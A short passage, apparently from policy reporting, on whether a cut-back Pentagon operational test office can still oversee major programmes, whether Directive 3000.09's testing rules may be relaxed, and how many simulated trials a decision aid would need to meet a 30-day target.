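POGO doubts that the smaller test office can meet its legal duty to oversee operational testing of all major programmes. The Barrier Removal Board can't waive that duty, because a statute imposes it. Directive 3000.09 is the department's own policy, so its testing requirements may be easier to relax, although the memorandum doesn't mention the directive by name.

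Some systems can be tested carefully and still meet the 30-day target. For a decision aid, a computer cluster could probably run 3,000 simulated trials of each of the eight combinations in the grid, which is 24,000 trials, or 800 a day for 30 days. But someone first has to build the scenarios and check the simulator against real trials, and then work out why any failures happened. That work needs experienced people, and the department has cut about half the civilian posts in its operational test office.
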